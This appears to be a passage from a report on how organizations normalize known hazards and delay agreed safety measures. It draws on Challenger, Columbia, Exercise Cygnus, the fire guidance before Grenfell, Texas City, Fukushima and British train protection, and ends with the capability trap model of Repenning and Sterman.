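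The reason given in 1984 had some support, because it relied on a laboratory test that could have failed. But the margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inch was only about 5 percent, and the calculation assumed that the first ring had sealed. In April 1985 the first ring did not seal, and the erosion was almost twice the supposed maximum. The reason given in January 1985 was worse, because it relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

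The engineers had also found one cause of the damage and decided to accept it. Before each launch, workers checked the seals by forcing gas between the two rings, which could blow holes in the putty that later let burning gas through. NASA raised the pressure of the check in early 1984 to ensure it would expose a bad ring. Field joints had shown damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half after the change. In 1985, eight of the nine flights returned with signs of heat or hot gas at one or more booster seals.

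After Thiokol took apart the nozzle joint from the April 1985 flight that June, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which under NASA's definition meant the shuttle could not fly until the problwas fixed or shown not to threaten the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The constraint covered the nozzle joint but not the field joint, the kind that later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why, since the calculation that had failed for one joint was also the basis for trusting the other. He answered that field joints already had the stronger leak test. On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error, but Thiokol had asked for the closure. The engineer who drafted the request told the commission's chairman that he had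 asked to close a problem he was still trying to fix "because I was asked to do it."

### A remedy on order

By then NASA had accepted a remedy called the capture feature, a steel lip that kept the two halves of the joint from bending apart. Another company had proposed it in 1982 for a lighter version of the booster. Ray recalled that Marshall's engineers debated adding it to the steel boosters but decided to wait for test results. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 steel segments that included it. On August 19, Marshall and Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the field joint's lack of a good second seal was "most critical" and that they should reduce the joint's rotation as soon as possible. In the same briefing, they said it was safe to keep flying and planned to introduce the capture feature in 27 months.

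An exhibit from the Rogers Commission's hearings shows that Marshall received a formal change proposal on January 20, 1986, eight days before the launch, and that the first parts were due in August. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's statement that management never recommended a redesign, although the commission was right that management never called for grounding the shuttle in the meantime.

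If the agreement date is August 1985, the redesign was due in about November 1987, so it was not yet overdue when Challenger was lost. Most of the delay came before the agreement, in the decision lag, which lasted more than two and a half years from the reclassification, or nearly eight years from Ray's report. Another agreed measure, a formal review of how the joints sealed, was late. NASA's deputy administrator ordered it in April 1984, to be finished by May 30, but Marshall and Thiokol did not complete it until the August 1985 briefing, nearly 15 months late. According to *The Challenger Accident*, headquarters stopped pressing for the review after the two officials most interested in the problem left NASA.

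The agreed redesign moved slowly. Thiokol's task force had five full-time engineers out of 2,500 at the company, and its manager began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" He complained that people were delaying the team "by every possible means." Thiokol was paying for the work itself. To get more money from NASA, it would have had to request a design change and so admit that its design had failed. Another Thiokol engineer had urged simple short-term measures in August, including thicker O-rings. These went into a test motor that NASA planned to fire in February 1986.

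The planned remedy may even have made the fault easier to tolerate. In December, Thiokol's engineer gave 17 reasons for closing the problem, including the task force's work so far and its plans for future tests, neither of which made the next flight any safer.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted a very cold night at the launch site in Florida. The O-rings were made of rubber, which springs back slowly when cold. In Thiokol's bench tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the moving metal, one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had still not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by teleconference that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

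George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but added that he would not go against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call for about 30 minutes. Two of their engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly's account to the Rogers Commission, a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A field joint on the right-hand booster was at about 31°F when the shuttle launched the next morning. The joint leaked, and the seven people on board died.

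The 53°F limit was based on the last accepted result, the O-ring temperature on the January 1985 flight. That flight had the worst leak of hot gas past a field joint's first ring that the engineers had seen. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in conditions NASA had already experienced. The engineers who tried to stop the launch were also using past flights as their standard, but they refused to extend it any further.

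### Schedule pressure or conformity

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process and managers under pressure to fly. NASA was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990, and the commission found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained it. Two NASA officials told investigators that managers had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next flight could go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this. Thiokol was negotiating a new contract in January 1986 while NASA was inviting competitors to bid for some of the work. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer.

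Vaughan began with much the same view, expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers" who had broken the rules, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). But she found in the original records that people had consistently followed NASA's decision procedures and that the commission had misunderstood their technical language. Managers and engineers believed that by following every rule they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

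Several facts support Vaughan's reading. NASA did stop flights to fix faults it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, so its managers did not always put the schedule first. Mulloy said nobody had ever recommended that the shuttle stay grounded until the erosion stopped. The managers also seem to have
 overlooked how strongly cold affected the joint, rather than gambled on it. Of the 20 earlier flights with joints at 66°F or above, only three had damage in a field joint, while all four flights at 63°F or below had it. The night before the launch, the managers compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Boisjoly and his colleagues had every reason to compare all the flights, but they hadn't done so either.

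Other facts do not fit Vaughan's account well. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's managers in Houston, but Marshall did not report this one. *The Challenger Accident*, which generally defends Marshall, says the center had evidently told Thiokol to cut a sentence about low temperatures from the conclusions of the August 1985 briefing. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but the chief astronaut, John Young, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about."

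Vaughan attributes most of this ignorance to what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's layers hide how serious a problem is even when nobody is trying to conceal it. After the January 1985 flight, for example, an 18-page analysis shrank to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature by the time it reached headquarters. That could happen innocently, since top-level reviews had many parts of the shuttle to cover, but it is harder to explain cutting an unwelcome sentence that way.

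On balance, Vaughan better explains why NASA accepted the fault for years, though the commission's account is stronger on the night before the launch. The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, because Vaughan agrees that the schedule mattered. She argues that NASA took deadlines and budgets so much for granted that it never fully analyzed ambiguous faults, since doing so would have meant delaying the schedule. The main disagreement is over whether managers knew they were trading safety for time, and there is little evidence that they knew this before that night.

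### Columbia, 2003

The loss of a second shuttle was a rough test of both explanations, because NASA had by then acted on many of the commission's recommendations. In January 2003, insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven crew members.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight and that foam had come off during most launches. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam strike at launch. Managers set these concerns aside because they believed foam could not hurt the shuttle and because they needed to keep to the schedule. They also assumed that nobody could do anything about serious damage, but the board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew. The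 board found that people throughout NASA had come to accept the foam loss "without sufficient engineering justification."

The board compared the organizational causes of the two accidents, found few differences, and concluded that the pattern had repeated. In both cases a long-standing fault had come to seem normal because earlier flights had returned safely despite it. NASA had transferred the managers responsible for the Challenger decisions or let them retire early. It had also set up a new safety office, but without the direct authority over all safety work that the Rogers Commission had called for. Safety staff at the NASA centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. If bad managers had been the main cause of the first accident, replacing them should have done more good.

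This supports Vaughan, but less independently than it seems, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. But the record of debris damage and the weakness of the safety office don't depend on her theory. The board's statement of causes, quoted in Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, also includes years of tight resources and "schedule pressures."

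### Has the standard moved?

An assessor who suspects normalization should compare the latest result with the standard that applied before the first departure from it. For the O-rings, this means comparing 0.171 inch of erosion with none. The organization's own papers will probably compare the result with last year's, so the assessor may have to find the original standard in design documents or early test plans.

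Relaxing a safety standard can be reasonable, because the original may have been stricter than necessary. But each change should be supported by a test that could have failed, run in the conditions the equipment will face, or by an understanding of the fault good enough to predict the next result. The laboratory work on cut O-rings partly met this requirement in 1984. After April 1985, when the prediction had failed, NASA kept flying, and its acceptance of the fault rested mainly on a revised leak test and the shuttle's record of returning safely.

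That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a disaster, which were too few to distinguish a safe shuttle from a very dangerous one. If every launch had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all 24 safely would still have been about 29 percent.

An assessor can also ask what result would have made the organization stop, and whether anyone wrote it down beforehand. NASA had calculated a maximum of 0.090 inch, but going far beyond it led only to a constraint that the same manager could impose and waive. If the organization says a remedy is coming, the assessor should ask what protects people until it arrives. The assessor can apply the same test to a written commitment, such as Anthropic's revised safety policy, by comparing the current text with the first version and looking for the evidence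 behind each change.

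## What public inquiries found about measures known to be needed

NASA had ordered a better booster joint but had not yet fitted it when Challenger broke apart. Official investigators of disasters in public health, housing, oil refining, nuclear power and rail have also found that people had discussed, and sometimes promised, remedies years earlier. Inquiries can usually demand documents and question witnesses, so they can often establish who agreed to what. In two of the five cases below, the British government had promised a measure and a date. In the other three, the owners of a Texas refinery had not followed their own standard, a Japanese power company had agreed only to a study, and Britain's railways had dropped the measure after deciding it cost too much.

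### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local agencies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the disease affected up to half the population and killed between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The organizers listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic."

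The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) reports that a subcommittee of the National Security Council, the group of ministers responsible for national security, ordered a program of work in February 2017. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. In March, officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to run the program, which they planned to finish by early 2018.

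In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, warned that the health department had not committed enough resources. In April 2018 two ministers set out another 12 months of work and promised an update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for a possible departure from the European Union without a deal. The subcommittee that had ordered the program never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him and that he had believed "essentially everything was in hand."

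Yellowhammer, the usual explanation for the delay, accounts for only part of it. Hammond's warning and the first missed deadline both came before the board stopped meeting, and the inquiry concluded that the work would have been late anyway. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer helped because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could later use against Covid-19. The inquiry also heard that the planning had improved stocks of critical medicines.

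By June 2020, officials judged that they had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons and partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published their table, and its later report counts the last two groups as 14 incomplete lessons. On June 9, 2020, the health minister Lord Bethell told the House of Lords that all the recommendations "were accepted and taken on board" (Hansard, *Tuesday 9th June 2020*, 2020). That may have been true, but the implementation lag starts when a recommendation is accepted.

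The count is also rough and could be too high or too low. Officials marked the lesson on staff absence as complete even though they had paused work on sending businesses a checklist about it. They also marked two lessons on overwhelmed hospitals as complete, based on unpublished briefing papers, while the health service was still writing the guidance its staff would use. But they listed the antiviral drug strategy as ongoing partly because they kept it under permanent review. One finished item, a draft emergency law, became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

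Completing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps, because the exercise dealt only with influenza and did not test ways of stopping the disease early. The subcommittee had asked officials to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission, but the board's work plan omitted them. That omission may have mattered more than any of the late items, but it would not appear in a count of completed lessons. Still, the inquiry concluded that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had properly acted on all its past exercises.

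### Fire guidance before Grenfell Tower

On July 3, 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, a London apartment block, killed six people. Frances Kirkham, the coroner who held the inquests, wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles, on March 28, 2013 (Kirkham, 2013, *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*). She asked his department to review Approved Document B, its official guidance on meeting the fire safety rules for buildings. She wanted the guidance to give clear advice on how fire spreads over outer walls, use language that ordinary builders could follow, and help people refurbishing older housing.

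Pickles (2013) replied in May that the department had commissioned research that would lead to a formal review and a new edition "in 2016/17." He rejected another of her recommendations, that owners of high-rise housing should have to keep information for firefighters on site, as "unnecessary and disproportionate." That was a refusal rather than a delay, though Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as 'disproportionate' in 2013 repeated in Grenfell Tower* reports that the next inquiry made the same recommendation.

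Grenfell Tower, another London apartment block, burned on June 14, 2017, killing 72 people. Its new cladding had a plastic core that burned fiercely. The new edition of the guidance had still not appeared. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, the department had delayed the promised work and merged it with other projects. By the time builders finished refurbishing the tower in mid-2016, the department had not clarified the guidance "in any significant respect."

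The new edition was about ten weeks late on the day of the fire if "2016/17" meant the British financial year. If it meant 2016 or 2017, as officials had put it to ministers, the department still had six months. Either way, an edition published on schedule would probably have come too late for the people choosing Grenfell's cladding. The problem was the schedule itself, which allowed three years or more for what could have been a fairly small job.

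The inquiry attributes the long timetable largely to the advice ministers received. Kirkham's request on outer walls was narrow, but Brian Martin, the official mainly responsible for the guidance, recommended a full review and did not give ministers the option of doing only what she had asked. He told the inquiry that he and his colleagues thought the work was not urgent because a 2006 revision had already dealt with part of the problem. This might have been a defensible reason to tell the coroner she was wrong, but the advice to ministers didn't include it.

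The advice to Pickles warned that a full review would disrupt the construction industry. The government was trying to cut regulation at the time, and its "one in, two out" policy required departments to offset new rules with larger cuts to old ones. Martin accepted that someone might have added the warning so that the advice would be well received. Pickles told the inquiry that he had tried to bring the review forward and had asked whether officials could do part of it separately. The inquiry found no record of this and concluded that he had not pursued any significant objection.

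It is harder to say when the department acknowledged the hazard. The guidance allowed panels on tall buildings if they met Class 0, a standard for how fire behaves on a surface, so a panel with a highly flammable core could pass. The inquiry found that the department had known since tests in 2001 that such products could perform very badly in a fire. The panels at Lakanal House did not even meet Class 0. When a laboratory tested them in November 2009, they performed so badly that its staff feared for their equipment. London's fire commissioner then suggested that the government advise housing providers across the country to check their panels. The department wrote to them, mentioning concerns about cladding and reminding them of the guidance, but did not ask for checks. Martin said the department concentrated on improving standards for future buildings and did not regard existing ones as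 part of its job.

The government published a clarified edition in July 2019, more than six years after Pickles's promise. Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2021) records a minister telling Parliament that the department had "considered and acted on" the coroner's recommendations. The statement would be fair if it covered the later work, but would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the department had acted before Grenfell.

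### The blowdown drum at Texas City

Oil refineries sometimes have to release flammable liquid and vapor quickly. At BP's refinery in Texas City, one unit sent them to a blowdown drum, a tank with a tall stack open to the air. A safer system sends them to a flare, which burns off the vapor. On March 23, 2005, workers overfilled a distillation tower, and liquid shot out of the drum's stack. The vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near trailers that stood as close as 121 feet to the drum.

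The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) is the official account of the explosion. In an earlier recommendation, the board recounted that in 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, cited the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, for the hazardous design of a similar drum at the site. OSHA suggested connecting the drum to a closed system such as a flare. Amoco defended the design, and OSHA dropped the citation.

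In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum with an identical one, which later failed. The company's own safety standards recommended connecting a drum to a flare during a modification of that size, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. A general standard is a weaker commitment than a promise to fix a particular drum, but Amoco had set this one itself. The standard also set a due date, which was the next major modification. Counted this way, the flare connection was about eight years overdue at the time of the explosion.

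Between 1995 and the explosion, the drum released flammable material in four other serious incidents. Each time, a vapor cloud formed at ground level but did not ignite. Anyone who took these incidents as evidence that the drum was safe would have made the same mistake NASA's managers made with the O-rings.

The investigators' main explanation was money. BP acquired the refinery in 1999 and soon ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending across its refineries. The Chemical Safety Board found that cost had discouraged refinery officials from replacing the drum with a flare system. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports the board's finding that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. The board also criticized OSHA for failing to enforce its own rules on hazardous chemicals. OSHA had concentrated its inspections on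 workplaces with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), although ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a rare explosion.

BP at first blamed mistakes by its staff. Workers did overfill the tower, but a flare would have protected people from that mistake. The Chemical Safety Board noted that the company later promised to get rid of this kind of equipment. If BP could afford that after the explosion, it could probably have afforded one flare before it.

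### The wave estimate at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, cutting power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave there might reach 15.7 meters. The reactors stood on ground about 10 meters above the sea.

According to the press report *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), Sakae Muto, then a senior manager responsible for nuclear plants, received the result in June 2008. He approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its guidelines for calculating tsunamis. Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear plants, had also received the result by June 2010, but the board of directors never discussed it. TEPCO took no specific protective measures.

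TEPCO had agreed to a study but not to building a higher seawall, so the wall was not overdue in the sense used for the railroads. The decision lag had lasted two years and nine months when the tsunami struck.

There were reasonable arguments for the study. The plant's existing tsunami estimate came from a method that the society had published in 2002 and the government accepted. The new figure relied on an official earthquake forecast that some experts doubted. TEPCO was also investigating the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in the ninth century. TEPCO (2011) reported that its survey found no sediment from that tsunami in the south of Fukushima Prefecture.

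But the study did not protect the plant in the meantime. Watertight doors or a backup generator on higher ground would have been quicker to install than a seawall, and useful against a range of wave heights. In June 2009, a tsunami specialist complained to a regulatory panel that it was ignoring the Jogan evidence. TEPCO showed the regulator its higher estimates on March 7, 2011, four days before the earthquake, at a meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

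Investigators of the Fukushima nuclear accident blamed the plant's operator, TEPCO. The Japanese parliament's commission found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO," and the US National Research Council concluded in 2014 that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor (both quoted in International House of Japan, 2026).

The courts were much less willing to blame individuals. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata of criminal negligence, finding that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a tsunami. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025, after Katsumata had died. In a separate shareholder suit, a district court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but an appeal court reversed the order in June 2025.

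These judgments count against any claim that the executives knew what was coming. They weaken the commission's finding less, because a company can manage an uncertain risk badly without any manager committing a crime. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has accepted that its own engineers and researchers could not estimate the scale of the earthquake and tsunami.

### British train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal, much like positive train control in the United States. In December 1988 a collision at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. The official investigation, led by Anthony Hidden, recommended fitting ATP across the network after trials on two routes, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. ATP would probably not have prevented the Clapham collision, though,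 because it enforces the signals. According to StrategicRISK, a wrongly installed signal showed green when it should have been red, and the driver was not at fault.

In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the railways would not fit ATP everywhere. His statement, in Hansard's *HC Deb 30 March 1995 vol 257 cc781-3W* (1995), is a good example of a reasoned refusal. He said the trials had shown the costs far outweighed the benefits. The accidents ATP could prevent accounted for about 3 percent of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides, and serious incidents involving red signals had become less common over five years. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw railway safety, agreed and thought other measures would save more lives for the money.

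One of the measures Mawhinney named was a device, still in development, to remind drivers who had stopped at a red signal not to start again. It might deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. Engineers were also specifying a cheaper system that would brake trains approaching a red signal too fast. New high-speed lines would still get full protection.

*'The Toss of a Coin', Chapter 13 / 1*, a memoir on ABCtales, recalls how the industry ranked its safety projects and puts the cost of ATP at around £14 million for each life saved. StrategicRISK reports that local authorities could afford only about £100,000 per life for extra safety measures. The memoir is a weak source and the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the first is 140 times the second, so a large gap would remain even if either were substantially wrong.

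The decision meets all four tests for telling a revision from a delay. Ministers announced it openly, and no fixed deadline had passed. They had new evidence from the trials, had reassessed the hazard, and proposed alternatives. Hidden had recommended holding trials first, so an unfavorable result was always a possible reason to stop.

Trains then passed red signals and crashed twice on the main line west of London, killing seven people at Southall in September 1997 and 31 at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999. ATP should prevent such accidents. The crashes don't prove that the 1995 decision was wrong, because the people who made it never claimed that such accidents would stop. But they expose two delays in what the railways had said they would do instead.

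The Great Western route was part of the trials of automatic train protection (ATP), and Mawhinney had said that the equipment there would stay in service. The express that crashed at Southall carried that equipment, but it was switched off. According to Brightmine's summary of a later joint inquiry into train protection, only the crash provided the incentive to bring the system into full operation. The cost of fitting ATP to the whole network was not relevant to this delay, because the railway had already installed the equipment on this route.

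The cheaper system, which became the Train Protection and Warning System, was also slow to arrive. The industry expected it to remove more than 80 percent of the risk that ATP would. Regulations made in 1999 required one system or the other across the network by the end of 2003, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 07 May 2002 vol 385 cc26-7W* (2002). That deadline was almost nine years after Mawhinney's statement, and both crashes happened in between. The case for dropping ATP depended partly on having a cheaper replacement, so the delay in introducing one is harder to defend than the original decision.

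In March 2001 the joint inquiry called for full protection by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 kilometers an hour, as Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported. The industry replied a year later that, with the cheaper system in place, an accelerated program would cost about £75 million per life saved and would cause more deaths overall by driving passengers onto the roads. The cost figures do not address the inquiry's broader complaint that it had found little evidence of long-term planning over 20 years in which very different organizations had run the railways.

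### Why the measures waited

The table shows how different these cases are when one asks what the organization had actually agreed to.

| Case | Hazard on record | What the organization had agreed | State at the time of the disaster | Main reasons for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise Cygnus | October 2016 | A program of work, due in early 2018 | 14 of 22 lessons incomplete in June 2020 | Too few staff, whom managers then moved; lapsed oversight |
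| Fire guidance | Tests in 2001 | A new edition in 2016/17 | Unpublished in June 2017 | Merged into a full review; reluctance to regulate |
| Texas City | Company standard in force by 1997 | A flare at the next major modification, which came in 1997 | No flare in 2005 | Cost; a regulator that gave way |
| Fukushima | Internal estimate in 2008, disputed | A study of the method | No new defenses in 2011 | More study |
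| British train protection | Hidden's recommendation after the 1988 crash | Trials, then a cheaper system from 1995 | Trial equipment off in 1997; cheaper system not yet in place in 1999 | Cost; weak long-term planning |

In three of the cases, one reason for waiting was to do more study. This was most useful in Britain, where the trial results changed the decision. TEPCO's study could also have changed its decision, but the plant remained exposed while the experts worked. Much of the problem with the fire guidance was that builders could not understand the text, and rewriting it clearly required no new research.

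A larger program can also delay a small measure. Kirkham's request was lost in a full review of the guidance. After Cygnus, officials left the overall plan for responding to a pandemic until last because it depended on updating a strategy from 2011. The Welsh government's board seems to have decided to wait for the same update. Settling the strategy before the details makes some sense, but it meant that one paused task could delay work across the country.

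Cost affected these decisions in different ways. British ministers published their reasons, compared automatic train protection (ATP) with alternatives and asked the regulator to check the result. At Texas City the pressure came from a general budget cut, which applies whether or not a particular piece of equipment is dangerous. An organization that cites cost should be able to produce a calculation dated before the accident.

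Nobody was effectively responsible for several of the measures. The committee that commissioned the Cygnus program stopped meeting, so nobody at that level was asking for results. Jenny Harries, who later ran the UK Health Security Agency, described border controls as a "wicked" issue that the public health agency could not resolve without help from almost every part of government. Martin's department did not consider existing apartment blocks with dangerous walls part of its job.

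Moving staff to another priority is the clearest cause in the Cygnus case, and Yellowhammer was an extreme example of a common problem. The inquiry heard that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had led the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, to rearrange its priorities.

Regulators also accepted delays. OSHA dropped its citation, and Japan's regulator left the tsunami question unresolved. The Health and Safety Commission also agreed to drop ATP, but it gave reasons and asked for a strategy on the alternatives within three months. Before the Grenfell fire, the department that wrote the guidance also decided how urgently to fix it, so no separate regulator could refuse the delay.

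These reasons, like the warning signs drawn from Turner's work, are more useful for deciding what to ask than for predicting an accident. A delay looks worst when nobody has reduced the risk in the meantime, as at Texas City and Fukushima.

### What happens to the inquiries' own recommendations

A British public inquiry normally disbands after it reports, which leaves the government to carry out the recommendations and report on its own progress. In 2018 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that no department was responsible for checking whether inquiries had their intended effect. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed that Parliament set up a committee to monitor inquiry recommendations.

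The government now agrees that Parliament should have an important role. According to the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), a House of Commons committee is considering how that role could work and should finish in early 2027. The proposal for monitoring delays has taken more than two years so far.

The Grenfell inquiry's final report made 58 recommendations, of which the government accepted 49 in full and nine in principle, according to Edwin Coe's *The Government's Annual Report 2026 on its response to the Grenfell Tower*. Three more were outstanding from the inquiry's first phase. In its latest figures, the government counted 30 of these 61 as complete and 31 as in progress by September 10, 2026.

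| Subject | Recommendations | Complete | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction industry | 28 | 9 | 32% |
| Fire and rescue services | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Response and recovery | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Vulnerable people and first-phase recommendations | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Total | 61 | 30 | 49% |

Progress is slowest on changes to the construction industry, whose products and practices were at the center of the disaster, partly because several of these changes need new laws. The UK Government expects to finish everything by the end of 2029, twelve and a half years after the fire, but its *Progress report May 2026* (2026) warned that consultations and the parliamentary timetable might force changes to the schedule.

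A recommendation listed as complete may not be working in practice. In September 2026 the government listed two recommendations on emergency response as complete. Its evidence was that ministers had decided how to strengthen intervention when a local body fails in an emergency, and that officials had set out a program to refresh guidance. The label may be fair if the inquiry asked only for a decision.

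By the end of July 2026, builders had finished removing dangerous cladding from 1,833 of the 4,697 buildings that the government was monitoring, or 39 percent. But the government estimates that those 4,697 are only 64 to 81 percent of the buildings it expects its programs to cover. Builders had finished about 25 to 32 percent of that larger total.

Approved Document B is also still changing. A consultation on further amendments closed on July 1, 2026, and the new Building Safety Regulator was analyzing more than 500 responses. Guidance has to keep up with new materials, and the 2019 edition came out after Kirkham's original request, so the new consultation doesn't mean that the request is still outstanding.

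The follow-up to Texas City looks better than Grenfell's. AIHA (2025) reported that the Chemical Safety Board had successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations by the explosion's twentieth anniversary in 2025. The board, unlike a disbanded inquiry, can still check the replies. The comparison is loose, because the board has had two decades and the Grenfell inquiry finished only in September 2024.

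## Overload, cost and policies kept only on paper: other causes of delay

Public inquiries examine individual disasters, so they cannot show how often short staffing or tight budgets delay safety measures at organizations that never have a disaster. Management researchers and economists have looked for such causes in ordinary factories, refineries and chemical plants. Few set out to study late safety measures, but much of what they found applies.

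### Overload and the capability trap

Companies spend heavily on improvement methods that have worked elsewhere, and most of them get little for it. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, looked for the reason in more than a dozen case studies, in industries from telecommunications to oil. Their model starts from a simple relation:

output = hours spent working × capability

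Capability here means how much an hour of work produces. It declines as machines wear and procedures go out of date, and people restore it through maintenance, training and removing the causes of defects. When output falls short, managers can push for more hours of work or for more improvement. Under pressure they push for hours, because extra hours help at once, whereas improvement can take months, or years in complex work such as product development. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, any more hours have to come from the time set aside for improvement. Capability then falls, output drops again and managers push harder. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

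An invented example shows why the trap is hard to notice. A team has 100 hours a week and normally spends 80 on releasing products and 20 on safety work, such as repairing tests and monitoring tools. Capability starts at 1. Each month it loses a tenth of its value, and each weekly hour of safety work adds back 0.005:

next month's capability = 0.9 × this month's capability + 0.005 × weekly hours of safety work

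Twenty hours of safety work keep capability at 1, so the team produces 80 units a week. The table compares this with three other choices.

| Month | 20 hours of safety work | 10 hours | 10 hours, then none from month 4 | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 77.8 | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
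| 6 | 80 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 84.3 |

Halving the safety work raises output for three months, so a manager who reviews the team every quarter will think the cut succeeded. Output falls below 80 in month 4. If the manager responds by cutting the remaining safety work, output rises to 86.5, which seems to confirm the decision. A month later it is below 80 again, and no safety work is left to cut. The team that increased its safety work looks worse than the original team until month 5.

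The example assumes that neglecting safety work eventually slows releases. Sometimes it does, because broken tests let through faults that somebody has to fix later. But a protection against rare disasters, like the flare that the Texas City refinery lacked, may add nothing to output. Neglecting it seems to bring only benefits until an accident happens, so the trap is probably harder to detect in safety than in the maintenance work that Repenning and Sterman studied.

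Managers in the trap also tend to think pressure achieves more than it does. In one of Repenning and Sterman's illustrations, pressure from above produces six more hours of work per person each week, two from less idle time and four from skipped training and improvement. The managers can't see where the extra hours come from, so they conclude that their staff had been slacking and overestimate the effect of pressure by a factor of three. Staff help to hide the problem. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first.

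The best evidence for the model comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991, Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, although its plants ran less of the time. The company built a training game around the model. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that had adopted the resulting program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants without it. Nobody assigned plants to the program at random, so those that adopted it may already have had better managers.

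At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team that had been through the same training stopped the plant from burning off butane. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. The delay does not fit a literal shortage of hours, since almost any team can find two weeks in eight years. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to a belief that there was no time and that nothing the team did would matter. An assessor who hears that staff were too busy should ask how many hours the measure needed.

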